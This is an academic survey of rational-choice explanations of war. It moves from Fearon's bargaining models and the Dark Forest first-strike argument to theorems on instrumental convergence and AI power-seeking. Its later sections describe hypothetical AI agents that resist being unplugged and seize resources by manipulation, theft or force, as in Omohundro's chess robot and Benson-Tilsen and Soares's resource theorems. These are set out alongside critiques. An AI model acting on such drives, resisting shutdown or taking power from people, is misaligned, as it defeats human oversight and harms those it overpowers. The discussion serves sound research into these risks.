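It doesn't help if A asks B first. A weak B gets 3 units if A thinks it is tough and only 1 if A knows the truth, so it will claim to be tough, and A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves for this kind of bargaining that such announcements leave the risk of war unchanged, except possibly where A chooses its demand at random. (In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, by contrast, talk could help because some governments wanted to match their rival's choice.)

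B can make its claim more believable by doing something a weak state would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army or staking its government's reputation on standing firm. But these actions are often convincing because they create a real danger of war, which a weak state is less willing to face.

Fearon illustrates this with the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia would say such things whether or not it meant to fight.

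The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is an example of secrecy about strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not just tell the Russians this, because they would not have believed it, and explaining its plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

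Gartzke (1999) points out in *War Is in the Error Term* that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the water example, an observer who knows everything A knows can say only that the chance of war is 40%. So even with a complete account of the structure, we might not be able to predict which disputes end in war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that secrecy doesn't explain long wars well, because after a few years of fighting each side knows a good deal about the other. Secrecy also doesn't explain the start of the Second World War well. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but it became more willing to fight as it became surer of them. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

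### Bargains that nobody can enforce

Two states can know everything about each other and still fight if one of them would break any settlement. Anarchy matters directly here because a strong enough third party could enforce a settlement.

Suppose that attacking first improves an agent's chances. Let A win with probability *p*₁ if it attacks first and *p*₂ if B does. If A holds *x* of the 10 units, it has no reason to attack as long as *x* is at least 10*p*₁ − 1. B has no reason to attack as long as its share, 10 − *x*, is at least 10(1 − *p*₂) − 1, which means that *x* can be at most 10*p*₂ + 1. Both conditions can hold only if 10*p*₁ − 1 is no more than 10*p*₂ + 1. More generally, no split is safe when

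(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ.

In words, peace fails when the gain in winning chances from moving first, multiplied by the stake, exceeds the combined costs of fighting.

If A wins 65% of the time when it attacks first and 55% when B does, the gain from attacking first is worth 1 unit and the combined costs of war are 2. A split that gives A between 5.5 and 6.5 units is still safe, although the range is half as wide as before. If the figures are 75% and 45%, the gain is worth 3 units. A then needs at least 6.5 units to prefer peace and B needs at least 4.5. That adds up to 11 units, but there are only 10, so under any split at least one of them does better by attacking.

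This result doesn't depend on greedy types hidden among peaceful ones, or on nervousness or mistakes. The chance that A and B will meet again doesn't prevent war, since the victim may not survive to retaliate. Of the results in the theory of war, this one comes closest to deriving conflict from structure, but it still assumes that each would attack a peaceful neighbour for a large enough gain. The inequality might not hold for an agent that hated killing, because its cost of fighting would be high.

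Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars on its own. In 1914 many leaders thought there was a great advantage in striking first, but their countries had been living at peace while holding the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that such an advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides prefer to war and makes other problems harder to solve.

Fearon considers *preventive* war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, more important in practice. Suppose the pool supplies 10 units this year and 10 next year, and whoever wins a war gets everything from then on. A would win with probability 0.3 this year but 0.9 next year, and a war costs each side 1 unit. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13 to B and 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 to A. A could offer B all of this year's water and 4 units of next year's. Both would prefer this to war, since B would get 14 and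 A would get 6.

But next year B could expect only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 from fighting, so A would be able to keep all 10 units. B can foresee that the most it can count on from peace is this year's 10 units, so it attacks now. It does so to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A is strong, not because it fears that A will attack it later.

Fearon's main example is German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army in 1914, although he thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war rather than causing the war by itself. He also notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving up some of its new strength.

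The same problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Powell shows that preventive war, first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic territory share a common cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that negotiates instead of attacking, for instance, gives its rival the chance to strike first. If the shift is small compared with what the two sides save by not fighting, they can still find a bargain that both will keep.

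Powell adds that keeping the peace may itself use up resources. Suppose the pool supplies 10 units every year and A and B each get 5, but each has to spend 2 a year on weapons to deter the other, leaving 3. A war would reduce the supply to 8 units a year, but the winner would keep all of it, with no rival left to deter. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth an average of 4 units a year to each, which is better than armed peace. Both would do better still by disarming, but neither can trust the other to do it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war, or into some form of dictatorship.

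These accounts explain how wars start better than how they end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that if states fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, we also need to know how fighting makes a bargain possible. A state could remove the problem by destroying its rival, but both sides survive many wars.

### Goods that cannot be divided

Suppose the 10 units of water are in a sealed tank and will spoil if anyone opens it to share them. Neither state getting the tank is acceptable to both, because the other state would get nothing when it could have expected more from a fight (5 units for A, 3 for B).

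Fearon accepted that an indivisible good could cause a rational war, but he didn't think this happened often. States can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, and they can take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause. A and B could draw lots for the tank, with a 60% chance for A and a 40% chance for B. The draw is worth 6 to A and 4 to B, so both prefer it to a war with the same odds. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result and can expect 3 by fighting, so it fights. Hobbes's advice to draw lots has this weakness, as mentioned earlier.

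### What the agents must be like

The bargaining range depends on several assumptions about A and B, even though none of them concerns a specifically human motive.

*Attitude to risk.* Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Suppose instead that each agent values half the water only a quarter as much as all of it. Allowing for the costs of fighting, A now needs about 7.1 units to give up its 60% chance of everything, and B needs about 5.5 to give up its 40% chance, so no split can satisfy both. An agent with such preferences need not be reckless, since it would also place little value on half the water if it needed nearly all of it to survive. Powell replies that these agents would still prefer drawing lots with the same odds to fighting, because that would avoid the costs of war. They too would need some way to make the loser accept the result.

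The bargain assumes that neither side enjoys fighting. If A and B each enjoyed a fight as much as 2 units of water, war would be worth 7 to A and 5 to B. No split of the 10 units could give both sides that much, and neither could drawing lots for them. An enforcer could stop these agents from fighting, but it could not offer them a settlement that both preferred to war.

Fearon assumes that rational agents disagree only when they have different information. But military experts often disagree about the same evidence. Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, calls the whole approach "hyper-rationalist". Fearon himself suspects that limits on reasoning may explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders who met firm resistance should often have concluded that the enemy was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear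 case of this in an international crisis.

The model also treats each state as a single agent. Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer war to a settlement if winning would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would be worse off. The faction would have no reason to fight if its domestic rivals could guarantee it as much in peacetime, but nothing can hold them to such a promise.

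### Ideally rational agents

Since Fearon's argument needs little psychology, it should also apply to agents much more rational than governments. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton uses it to ask when artificial general intelligences would fight and suffer losses that they would all rather avoid. Clifton assumes that they maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever gives them the best average result by their own standards and beliefs.

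Agents of this kind might be much better than states at solving the problems Fearon describes. They could let others inspect copies of themselves to prove what they want or how strong they are. They could also commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. But Clifton doubts they would always manage this. In a race with rivals, they might not have time to make themselves transparent, and some facts about very complex agents might be too hard to verify. They might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they could make such commitments.

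Clifton adds a cause that Fearon leaves out, because Fearon assumes that agents will settle on a peaceful equilibrium if one exists. Suppose A irrevocably commits itself to fight unless it gets at least 6.5 units, while B, without knowing this, does the same for 4. Each demand is within the bargaining range, and each may be a sensible gamble given what the agent expects of the other. But together the demands total 10.5 units, so A and B fight. Clifton calls this *miscoordination*. Being better at making commitments doesn't prevent it and may make it worse, since a commitment that an agent could quietly abandon would do less harm.

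Preferences still matter for ideally rational agents. Clifton notes that a spiteful agent loses less by fighting, because it counts the other's losses as gains. Some agents might also prefer punishing a rival forever to accepting a settlement they dislike. The definition of rationality doesn't rule out such preferences, though Clifton thinks the extreme cases are unlikely.

### The assumptions behind bargaining and war

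Structural realists assume anarchy, weapons that can be used for attack, and uncertainty about what other states want or will want. Their argument also requires that states care a great deal about survival, and that at least some are greedy or look as if they might become greedy.

In Fearon's and Powell's models, no one enforces agreements and fighting always wastes something. War requires a further condition, such as a first-strike advantage, a rapid shift in power or a peace that is expensive to maintain. If none of these holds, war requires private information and a reason to mislead. The agents want more of the stake for themselves and would fight if they stood to gain more than they would lose, but they get no pleasure from fighting. They judge risky choices by their average payoff, draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and, unless they make incompatible commitments, find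 a peaceful bargain when there is one that will hold.

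## The Dark Forest argument for striking first

Clifton's artificial agents might prove what their goals are by letting others inspect them. Two civilisations light years apart could hardly do this, and neither would know how the other thinks. A character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) concludes that each civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other it finds.

### From two axioms to a first strike

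The argument starts in the novel's opening scene, which appeared in English as *The Dark Forest, Prologue* (Liu 2015). An astrophysicist, Ye Wenjie, suggests that a sociologist, Luo Ji, should found a "cosmic sociology" on a few axioms, like Euclid's geometry. She thinks this is possible because distance hides the messy details of each society, just as it turns stars into points. Her axioms are:

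1. "Survival is the primary need of civilization."
2. "Civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant."

Ye adds that Luo will need two more concepts, "chains of suspicion" and "the technological explosion", and Luo works out the rest himself. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, compares Luo's argument to structural realism because it ignores what civilisations are like inside, which Luo describes as "all identical".

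Suppose civilisation A detects civilisation B. A might reason as follows:

1. A can't tell whether B is peaceful, or whether B thinks A is peaceful, and so on. This is the chain of suspicion. Messages take years to arrive, and a hostile B could send the same friendly ones as a peaceful B.
2. B's technology could leap ahead before A hears from it again, so A isn't safe even if B is weak now. This is the technological explosion.
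3. Both civilisations keep growing and need the same finite matter, so B may eventually have a reason to attack. This is the second axiom.
4. By the first axiom, A puts survival above anything it could gain from contact, so it won't risk destruction for the sake of trade or friendship.
5. A is therefore safest if it hides, and if it destroys B before B can attack.

The last step requires that strikes usually work and don't bring a worse danger on the attacker, and neither axiom includes that premise.

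Scarcity appears only in the third step, where it gives B a motive to attack. A would have little reason to be afraid if nobody could have a reason to attack, but scarcity is only one possible reason. A civilisation that attacked strangers out of hatred, or because of a faulty machine, would be just as dangerous in a universe with unlimited matter. Once A is afraid, it no longer matters why B might attack. The second axiom also assumes that civilisations keep growing. One that stopped when it had enough would not need anyone else's matter.

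### When striking is the safer bet

Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, models the argument as a game and proves that the two axioms don't imply the conclusion. Even if matter is finite and civilisations put survival first, peace could last if they could verify each other's intentions, if a stronger power punished attackers, if strikes almost never worked, or if messages travelled fast enough for the threat of retaliation to deter attacks. Finite matter does not appear in Ou's equations. Ou suggests that competition for it would make strangers more likely to be dangerous, but does not prove this.

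Suppose that none of those conditions holds and that A and B have located each other. A strike destroys its target with probability *q*. If it fails, it reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back with the same chance of success. Leaving aside the resources a strike uses, A dies with probability (1 − *q*)*q* if it strikes and *rq* if it waits, where *r* is the chance that B will strike. Striking is safer only when *r* is greater than 1 − *q*.

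If 70% of strikes succeed, for example, striking carries a 21% risk of death for A. Waiting carries a 14% risk if B has a 20% chance of striking, and a 35% risk if B has a 50% chance. So A should strike only if it thinks B's chance of striking is above 30%. Because striking endangers A too, the first axiom doesn't imply that A should strike at the slightest suspicion, even if A cares only about survival.

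The chain of suspicion doesn't necessarily raise A's fear to that level either. Suppose 10% of civilisations attack regardless of what they expect others to do. If the share of peaceful civilisations that attacked out of fear always equalled the current level of fear, fear would rise from 10% to 19%, then 27%, and eventually 100%. An early version of Ou's derivation reached certainty this way, but Ou later corrected it because the premises don't imply that fear turns into attacks at that rate. If every peaceful civilisation has a breaking point of 30%, meaning it attacks only once fear reaches 30%, fear stays at 10%. As in Schaefer and Sohn's model, the result depends on how the breaking points are distributed.

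With these numbers A and B are in an assurance game, so to predict war we need a reason they would end up in the worse of its two equilibria. One candidate is *risk dominance*. In a symmetric game with two choices, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action does better on average against a partner who is equally likely to do either. In Moehler's version of the assurance game, staying peaceful against such a partner is worth 1 on average and attacking is worth 1.5, so war is risk-dominant even though both sides prefer peace. In Ou's game, if 10% of players attack unconditionally and launching a strike lowers the attacker's payoff very little, war is risk-dominant when strikes succeed more than 45% of the time. Ou also proves that if each side observes the chance of success with a small error, both choose the risk-dominant action.

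Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, apply the same idea to contact with extraterrestrials. As Dam (2026) reports in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, they start from a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Their fear comes from a lack of communication rather than from scarcity. They argue that people can learn an unknown language only by interacting with its speakers in a shared context, so exchanging radio signals would convey no meaning. Even the cheap talk that sometimes helped Baliga and Sjöström's governments would then be impossible. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk and that spreading the location of an alien civilisation would be dangerous, but they don't recommend a first strike.

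In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that the two sides could avoid this Hobbesian trap. If we found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more that we had not found. Since none of them has attacked us, something may be preventing attacks. If both sides assume that the other is unlikely to attack, neither has to strike first. That assumption would make peace the better choice in an assurance game, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Jebari and Asker leave open what prevents the attacks, and perhaps nobody has noticed us yet. Our own survival is also weak evidence, because only civilisations that have survived can consider the question. The survival of a conspicuous neighbour would be better evidence.

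### Hiding compared with attacking

Hiding is much easier to justify than striking. Suppose broadcasting raises A's chance of detection by 10 percentage points. If 10% of strangers attack and 70% of strikes succeed, detection carries a 7% risk of death, so broadcasting adds 0.7 percentage points to A's total risk. If A puts survival first, it will keep quiet even when it completely trusts every peaceful civilisation.

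Ou's simulations show the same difference. In one of them, successful strategies spread among a hundred civilisations. Broadcasting fell from 70% to at most 5%. Striking also nearly disappeared, although it was risk-dominant in the two-player theory. Civilisations mostly found others that had not found them, so a strike rarely prevented an attack and sometimes exposed the striker.

In Ou's other simulation, civilisations grew and calculated the risks for themselves. Civilisations that were not hostile by nature struck 68% of those they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1% of their equals. They attacked about as often when there were no hostile civilisations. When Ou kept all civilisations equally strong, none struck first. So the growth assumed in the second axiom can matter even where the scarcity it assumes does not, because growth makes some civilisations strong enough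 to attack others with little risk. First strikes also almost stopped when Ou made them a hundred times more burdensome for the attacker.

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) describes a simulation in which civilisations' motives affected the outcome. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Civilisations that cared about everyone could also attack first when they were unsure of others' intentions.

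### Civilisations that nobody has detected

Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first and found that ten assume a known set of players. But no agent can be certain that it has found everyone nearby. If civilisation A is considering an attack on civilisation B, an undetected third civilisation might punish A for attacking, destroy B on its own, or help A. Janne Korhonen had made a similar point in 2013. By Korhonen's formula, an attacker that is 95% sure of each of four conditions for escaping punishment still has about a 19% chance of being punished.

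Liu's plot relies on such strangers. Luo Ji deters the aliens who are about to invade Earth by threatening to broadcast their planet's position. The broadcast would also expose Earth, and some unknown civilisation would then destroy both planets. If such civilisations exist, an attacker has good reason to worry about being observed.

In Dam's model, civilization A has located civilization B and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Time runs in steps, and A wants to still exist at the start of as many steps as possible. Dam proves that, over two or more later steps, A cannot know that one option is at least as good as another unless it knows that the other would be fatal to A. This is true even if A knows everything about B.

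A can still ask how likely an unseen agent would have to be to act before this could change its choice. Dam's answer is the threshold

*m*/(*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Here *n* is the number of steps after the first, and *m* is how many more steps A expects from its preferred option than from the alternative if no unseen agent acts. The number *a* is A's chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, since accidents can also end it.

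The term *a*(*n* − 1) is the largest advantage that unseen agents could give the alternative over A's preferred option. Their responses to A's choice cannot affect whether A reaches the first two steps, so they can affect only the remaining *n* − 1. At worst, A would reach none of these after taking its preferred option, but would have had probability *a* of reaching each one after taking the alternative. If an unseen agent acts with probability *w*, the preferred option's average advantage could therefore be as low as (1 − *w*)*m* − *wa*(*n* − 1), which is zero at the threshold.

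Suppose A knows that B will attack in every later step. B's attacks succeed 99% of the time, A's strikes succeed 90% of the time, *a* is 0.9, and there are two later steps. Whatever A does, it is present for the first step and has a 90% chance of reaching the second. Its chance of reaching the third is 73% if it strikes and less than 1% if it does neither. A can therefore expect 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither, so *m* is 0.72. The threshold is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or about 0.445. As long as A thinks the probability that an unseen agent will act is no higher than this threshold, striking is its better choice, whatever else it believes about unseen agents.

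To see what can go wrong above the threshold, suppose an unseen guardian may exist that would destroy B before B attacks. It would protect A if A has held back and attack A if A has struck. If the guardian exists, A gets nearly 2.8 steps by holding back and about 1.9 by striking. If the chance that it exists is 40%, striking still gives A more steps on average (2.34, against 2.26 for holding back). If the chance is 50%, holding back gives more (2.35, against 2.26 for striking).

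The threshold falls to 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred. Since A has a 10% chance of dying in every step even when nobody attacks it, destroying B can never gain A more than about 7.3 steps. A guardian that kept A safe from everything could gain it up to 179 steps over the two hundred, so even a small chance of such a guardian could outweigh the benefit of striking. This steep fall depends on extremely powerful helpers. If no unseen agent helps A, the threshold stays at about 0.47 for all three lengths of time.

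Dam's theorem does not show that striking is wrong, and Dam writes that the results "recommend no course". Above the threshold, some beliefs about unseen agents favour another option, but others still favour striking. A guardian that rewards restraint and punishes attacks is rather a special case, and an A that considered it implausible could reasonably strike even if it thought some unseen agent would probably act. The threshold is also below one half for every option, so arguments for holding back have the same weakness. (An A that knows every other option would be fatal is an exception, because it has nothing to lose.)

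Unseen agents can even make a strike safer. In one of Dam's examples, B is harmless, but a strong unseen attacker knows where A is. If A strikes B, it reveals itself to a weak attacker, which attacks A first and usually fails. The strong attacker is then less sure of finding A alive, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. A survives for an average of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had neither struck B nor revealed itself.

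### Can we assume that survivors want to survive?

Dam assumes that A wants only to survive for as long as possible, which is a psychological assumption in the broad sense. Dam defends it by saying that survival is "the only assumption one can make about agents that have survived". Agents that did nothing to protect themselves have presumably died out more often than others.

But an agent can survive by luck, or because it lives far from anyone else. Selection can also favour agents that sacrifice themselves for their copies, like the *E. coli* cells that burst to release their toxin. Dam's own model includes "hostile" agents, which want to destroy others' capacity to act and don't value their own survival for its own sake. They have survived too, so we can't infer from an agent's survival that it wants to survive. (Whether nearly any goal would give an agent a reason to stay alive is another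 matter, which writers on artificial agents have taken up.)

Even if survivors want to survive, they may also want other things. An agent might accept a slightly shorter life rather than kill a peaceful neighbour. Ou accepts that the Dark Forest's conclusions become less extreme if civilisations will trade some safety for other goals.

In Liu's trilogy, Cheng Xin makes such a trade. She takes over the deterrent from Luo Ji and, when the aliens attack, decides on moral grounds not to trigger it. The aliens had studied both of them and put Luo's "degree of deterrence" at about 90% and Cheng's at 10%, so they attacked as soon as she took over. Their decision depended on one person's psychology, although the structure of the universe had not changed.

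Doubts about the goal of survival weaken Liu's argument more than they weaken Dam's theorem, because the theorem is about what an agent can conclude if it wants to survive. Dam proves that, for hostile agents, almost no comparison between options is certain once unseen agents have had time to respond.

### What the Dark Forest takes for granted

Liu's argument assumes that there is no enforcer, messages are slow, technology can advance suddenly, strikes usually succeed and no third party will change the outcome. Finite matter gives civilisations a motive to attack, but another motive would also suffice. Civilisations can detect each other but cannot learn each other's intentions. The argument also requires that they put survival first, and that some are willing to attack a peaceful stranger or are suspected of it. They must also consider each other's fears and, where peace and war are both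 equilibria, choose the action with the higher expected payoff if the other side is equally likely to attack or refrain.

Dam's environment includes undetected agents, which may help or harm the agent making the decision. That agent may know everything about the one it has located, but it can never be sure it has found all its neighbours. It wants only to survive as long as possible, and it compares its options by expected survival time.

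## Artificial agents with arbitrary goals

Dam's theorem is about an agent that wants to survive. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive and acquire resources, so we don't need to assume a desire to survive. Two agents could then compete for water even if each valued water and its own survival only as means to other goals.

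Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It would play better with more computing power, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. If others own these resources, the robot has a motive to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this general idea *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means.

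The robot is ready to kill because nothing in its goal counts against murder. Omohundro writes that agents act on such drives "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and recommends building agents with cooperative goals. So although the argument assumes very little about what the agents want, it makes the substantial assumption that they don't care about harming others. A robot that wanted to win at chess without hurting anyone would have just as much use for computing power, but it wouldn't murder people to get it.

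### A theorem about taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the claim mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, the universe consists of a finite number of *regions*, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Its resources determine which actions are possible, and an action may use up resources or produce more. A resource can be anything that makes more actions possible, such as energy, matter or a technique.

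The agent's utility is the sum

*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ,

where each term depends only on the final state of one region. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy makes this sum largest. It is *indifferent* to a region if its utility for that region is the same whatever happens there. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows and at some point produces extra ones.

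Suppose A controls the irrigation of an orchard and values only the number of trees that live. There are 10 trees, each needs one unit of water to live, and A has 6 units. B lives beside a pool of 4 units, and A is indifferent to what happens there. A also has a spare pump, which it can use at the pool and get back undamaged. A can then save the other 4 trees by pumping the pool dry, and it gives up almost nothing it values by doing so.

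Benson-Tilsen and Soares first prove a lemma about a region to which the agent is indifferent. Suppose a feasible strategy gains no resources from that region, and the region contains a cheap lunch that borrows only resources the strategy leaves idle. If the agent adds the cheap lunch to its strategy, the new strategy is also feasible and has exactly the same utility.

The proof works forward through time. At the first step the agent has the same resources as before. In a cheap lunch the agent borrows only idle resources and returns them, so from the second step on it always has at least as much as it would have had otherwise. It can therefore still do everything it was going to do in the other regions, which end up in the same states. The region it takes resources from may end up in a different state, but the agent doesn't care about that.

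The lemma shows only that A loses nothing by pumping. Two further results give A a reason to do it:

- If the extra resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A can save 6 trees without the pool and 10 with it, so it takes water from the pool.
- This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little. If A's utility for the pool can vary by at most 3, the four extra trees still outweigh any harm done there. If it can vary by 5, the theorem no longer applies, and A may leave the pool alone.

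The first result depends on scarcity, because the extra resources must be useful. If A already had 10 units of water, it would have no reason to visit the pool.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region and there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region, except perhaps one. If it does care about the region, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns the others or turns them into 1s. In both cases, inhabitants who wanted to keep their 0s would lose all of them, except perhaps one.

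Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that their agents trade for resources only as long as this brings more than "taking those resources by force or other means". This is their reply to writers who had argued that powerful machines would cooperate with us because trade is useful. They also argue that an indifferent agent that can always use more resources will spare the Earth only if stripping it takes more resources than it yields. This answers the claim that machines would leave us alone because space contains so much energy and matter.

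### Adding someone who resists

Only one agent, A, makes choices in this model. B is part of the pool, which changes only in response to what A does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model covers other agents only if A can predict how they will affect the results of its actions.

Suppose B can defend the pool. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting the 4 units, and A loses the equivalent of 3 units either way. A's expected gain from a fight is therefore 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1. The theorem no longer applies, because A could end up with less than it started with. But if B gives way, A gets all 4 units without a fight. So whether A should attack depends on how B will respond.

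B's response depends on how much it would lose by fighting. If B would also lose 3 units, it does better to give way, and A takes the pool unopposed. If B would lose only 1 unit, it will resist, and A, foreseeing this, stays at home. Nobody fights in either case. For both to prefer fighting to giving up the water, each must lose less than 2 units by fighting. If each would lose 1, each can expect a net gain of 1 unit from fighting, but they would get 2 each by dividing the pool. This again raises Fearon's question of why rational agents would fail to agree on a bargain.

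The theorem shows that agents have a motive to take resources, but not that they will fight. It applies best when one agent is so much stronger that the other's response hardly matters, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are mainly worried about machines far more powerful than humanity, so leaving out the opponent is a reasonable simplification for their purpose, but it is a serious omission in an argument for *mutual* conflict.

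### Power for agents with unknown goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best known of the later theorems, which concerns what an agent would do under most of the goals it might have. These later theorems don't divide the world into regions. Thorstad (2026) explains the 2021 theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

Suppose a machine can switch itself off, go into a room on the left or go into one on the right. The three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, but we don't know which has which value. Of the six ways to assign the values, two make switching off best and four make staying on best. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options one choice leaves open include a relabelled copy of the options another leaves open, then at least as many rearrangements of the agent's values favour the first choice as favour the second.

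The theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but did not prove, that agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". An argument for conflict depends on this conjecture.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, assuming little about an agent's designers, finds only a few convergent goals: keeping options open, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow also points out that overpowering humans might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

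In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more general version of the thesis. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one path leaves open everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to take the path with more options. If the extra power would let the agent improve its prospects whatever its goals, as more money or energy might, the agent takes that path with probability 1.

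Often neither path gives more power than the other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On the first path, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving an equal chance of each of the rest. On the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome (worth 0) and likes the rest equally (worth 1 each) can expect 1 on the first path and 5/6 on the second. An agent that wants one outcome (worth 1) and places no value on the others can expect 1/3 on the first and 1/2 on the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what agents will choose without further information about their goals.

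The thesis is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a chance of nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. It is less useful in a world like ours, where nobody can get that much power and pursuing it is risky. Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. If friends order a pizza together and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. One agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others' when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. The theorems therefore don't establish that agents' goals compete, which was the second premise of the original argument.

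### From useful to worth taking

Thorstad's main objection is that a resource can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at others' expense. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone arguing that artificial agents will overpower humanity has to show that the agents want power strongly enough to accept overpowering humanity to get it.

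Thorstad finds the theorem about regions unsurprising, because an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, just as Thorstad grinds coffee beans without worrying about their welfare. The weight that the agent gives to each region comes from outside the model, presumably from its designers. If they gave the human region a large weight, the same theorems would predict that the agent moves resources into it. The agents are also oddly foolish, because they are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to consider reasons against doing so.

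Thorstad later added a puzzle about counting goals, in which the machine's off switch is replaced with a place where it can count sheep in ten different ways but can never leave. There are now twelve possible outcomes, and across all the ways of ranking them, a kind of sheep-counting comes first ten times out of twelve. If most goals therefore favour counting sheep, we could make machines harmless by telling them about this place. It seems more likely that a sensible machine would see little difference between the ten kinds of sheep-counting. But then we can't infer much from the number of outcomes about what the machine will choose, and the argument that most goals favour staying on has the same weakness.

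Defenders can reply that caring about others prevents conflict only if the agent cares about them more than about what it stands to gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this for their model, and the gain may grow as an agent becomes more capable. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than a love of it, so the possibility of aversion doesn't cancel the general tendency to seek power. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming.

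This is a good reason to be careful when building such an agent. It doesn't show that conflict follows from structure, because it relies on our ignorance of the agent's goals. The competing goals of the animals discussed earlier came from selection, whereas an artificial agent's goals come from training, which its developers choose. Tarsney says that nothing in the paper shows that real artificial agents will have anything like random goals.

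### Is the danger in the plans or in the agent?

Two writers on AI risk, Rob Bensinger and Zack M. Davis, attribute the danger to plans rather than to the agent that carries them out. In 2023 Bensinger asked readers to imagine picking a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some extremely ambitious technical goal, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, although nobody designed it to do so. Davis likewise calls instrumental convergence a fact about the space of possible plans, not about the psychology of AI.

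Turner replies that a set of plans doesn't do anything until something selects one of them. Suppose 100 plans would get A the 4 units of water its orchard lacks. In 97 of them A takes the water from B, and in the other three it digs a new well. If A picks a plan at random, it has a 97% chance of taking B's water. If A first rejects every plan that involves theft, it will dig. The number of plans of each kind and the difficulty of digging are facts about the environment, but A's choice also depends on how A searches and what it refuses to do.

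Turner accepts that the danger lies in the task if no safe plan would succeed. When safe plans exist but are harder to find or less likely to work, the environment determines how much success an agent must give up for safety, but whether it does so depends on the agent. Treating the choice among plans as random, as Bensinger does, is therefore an assumption about how an AI system selects them.

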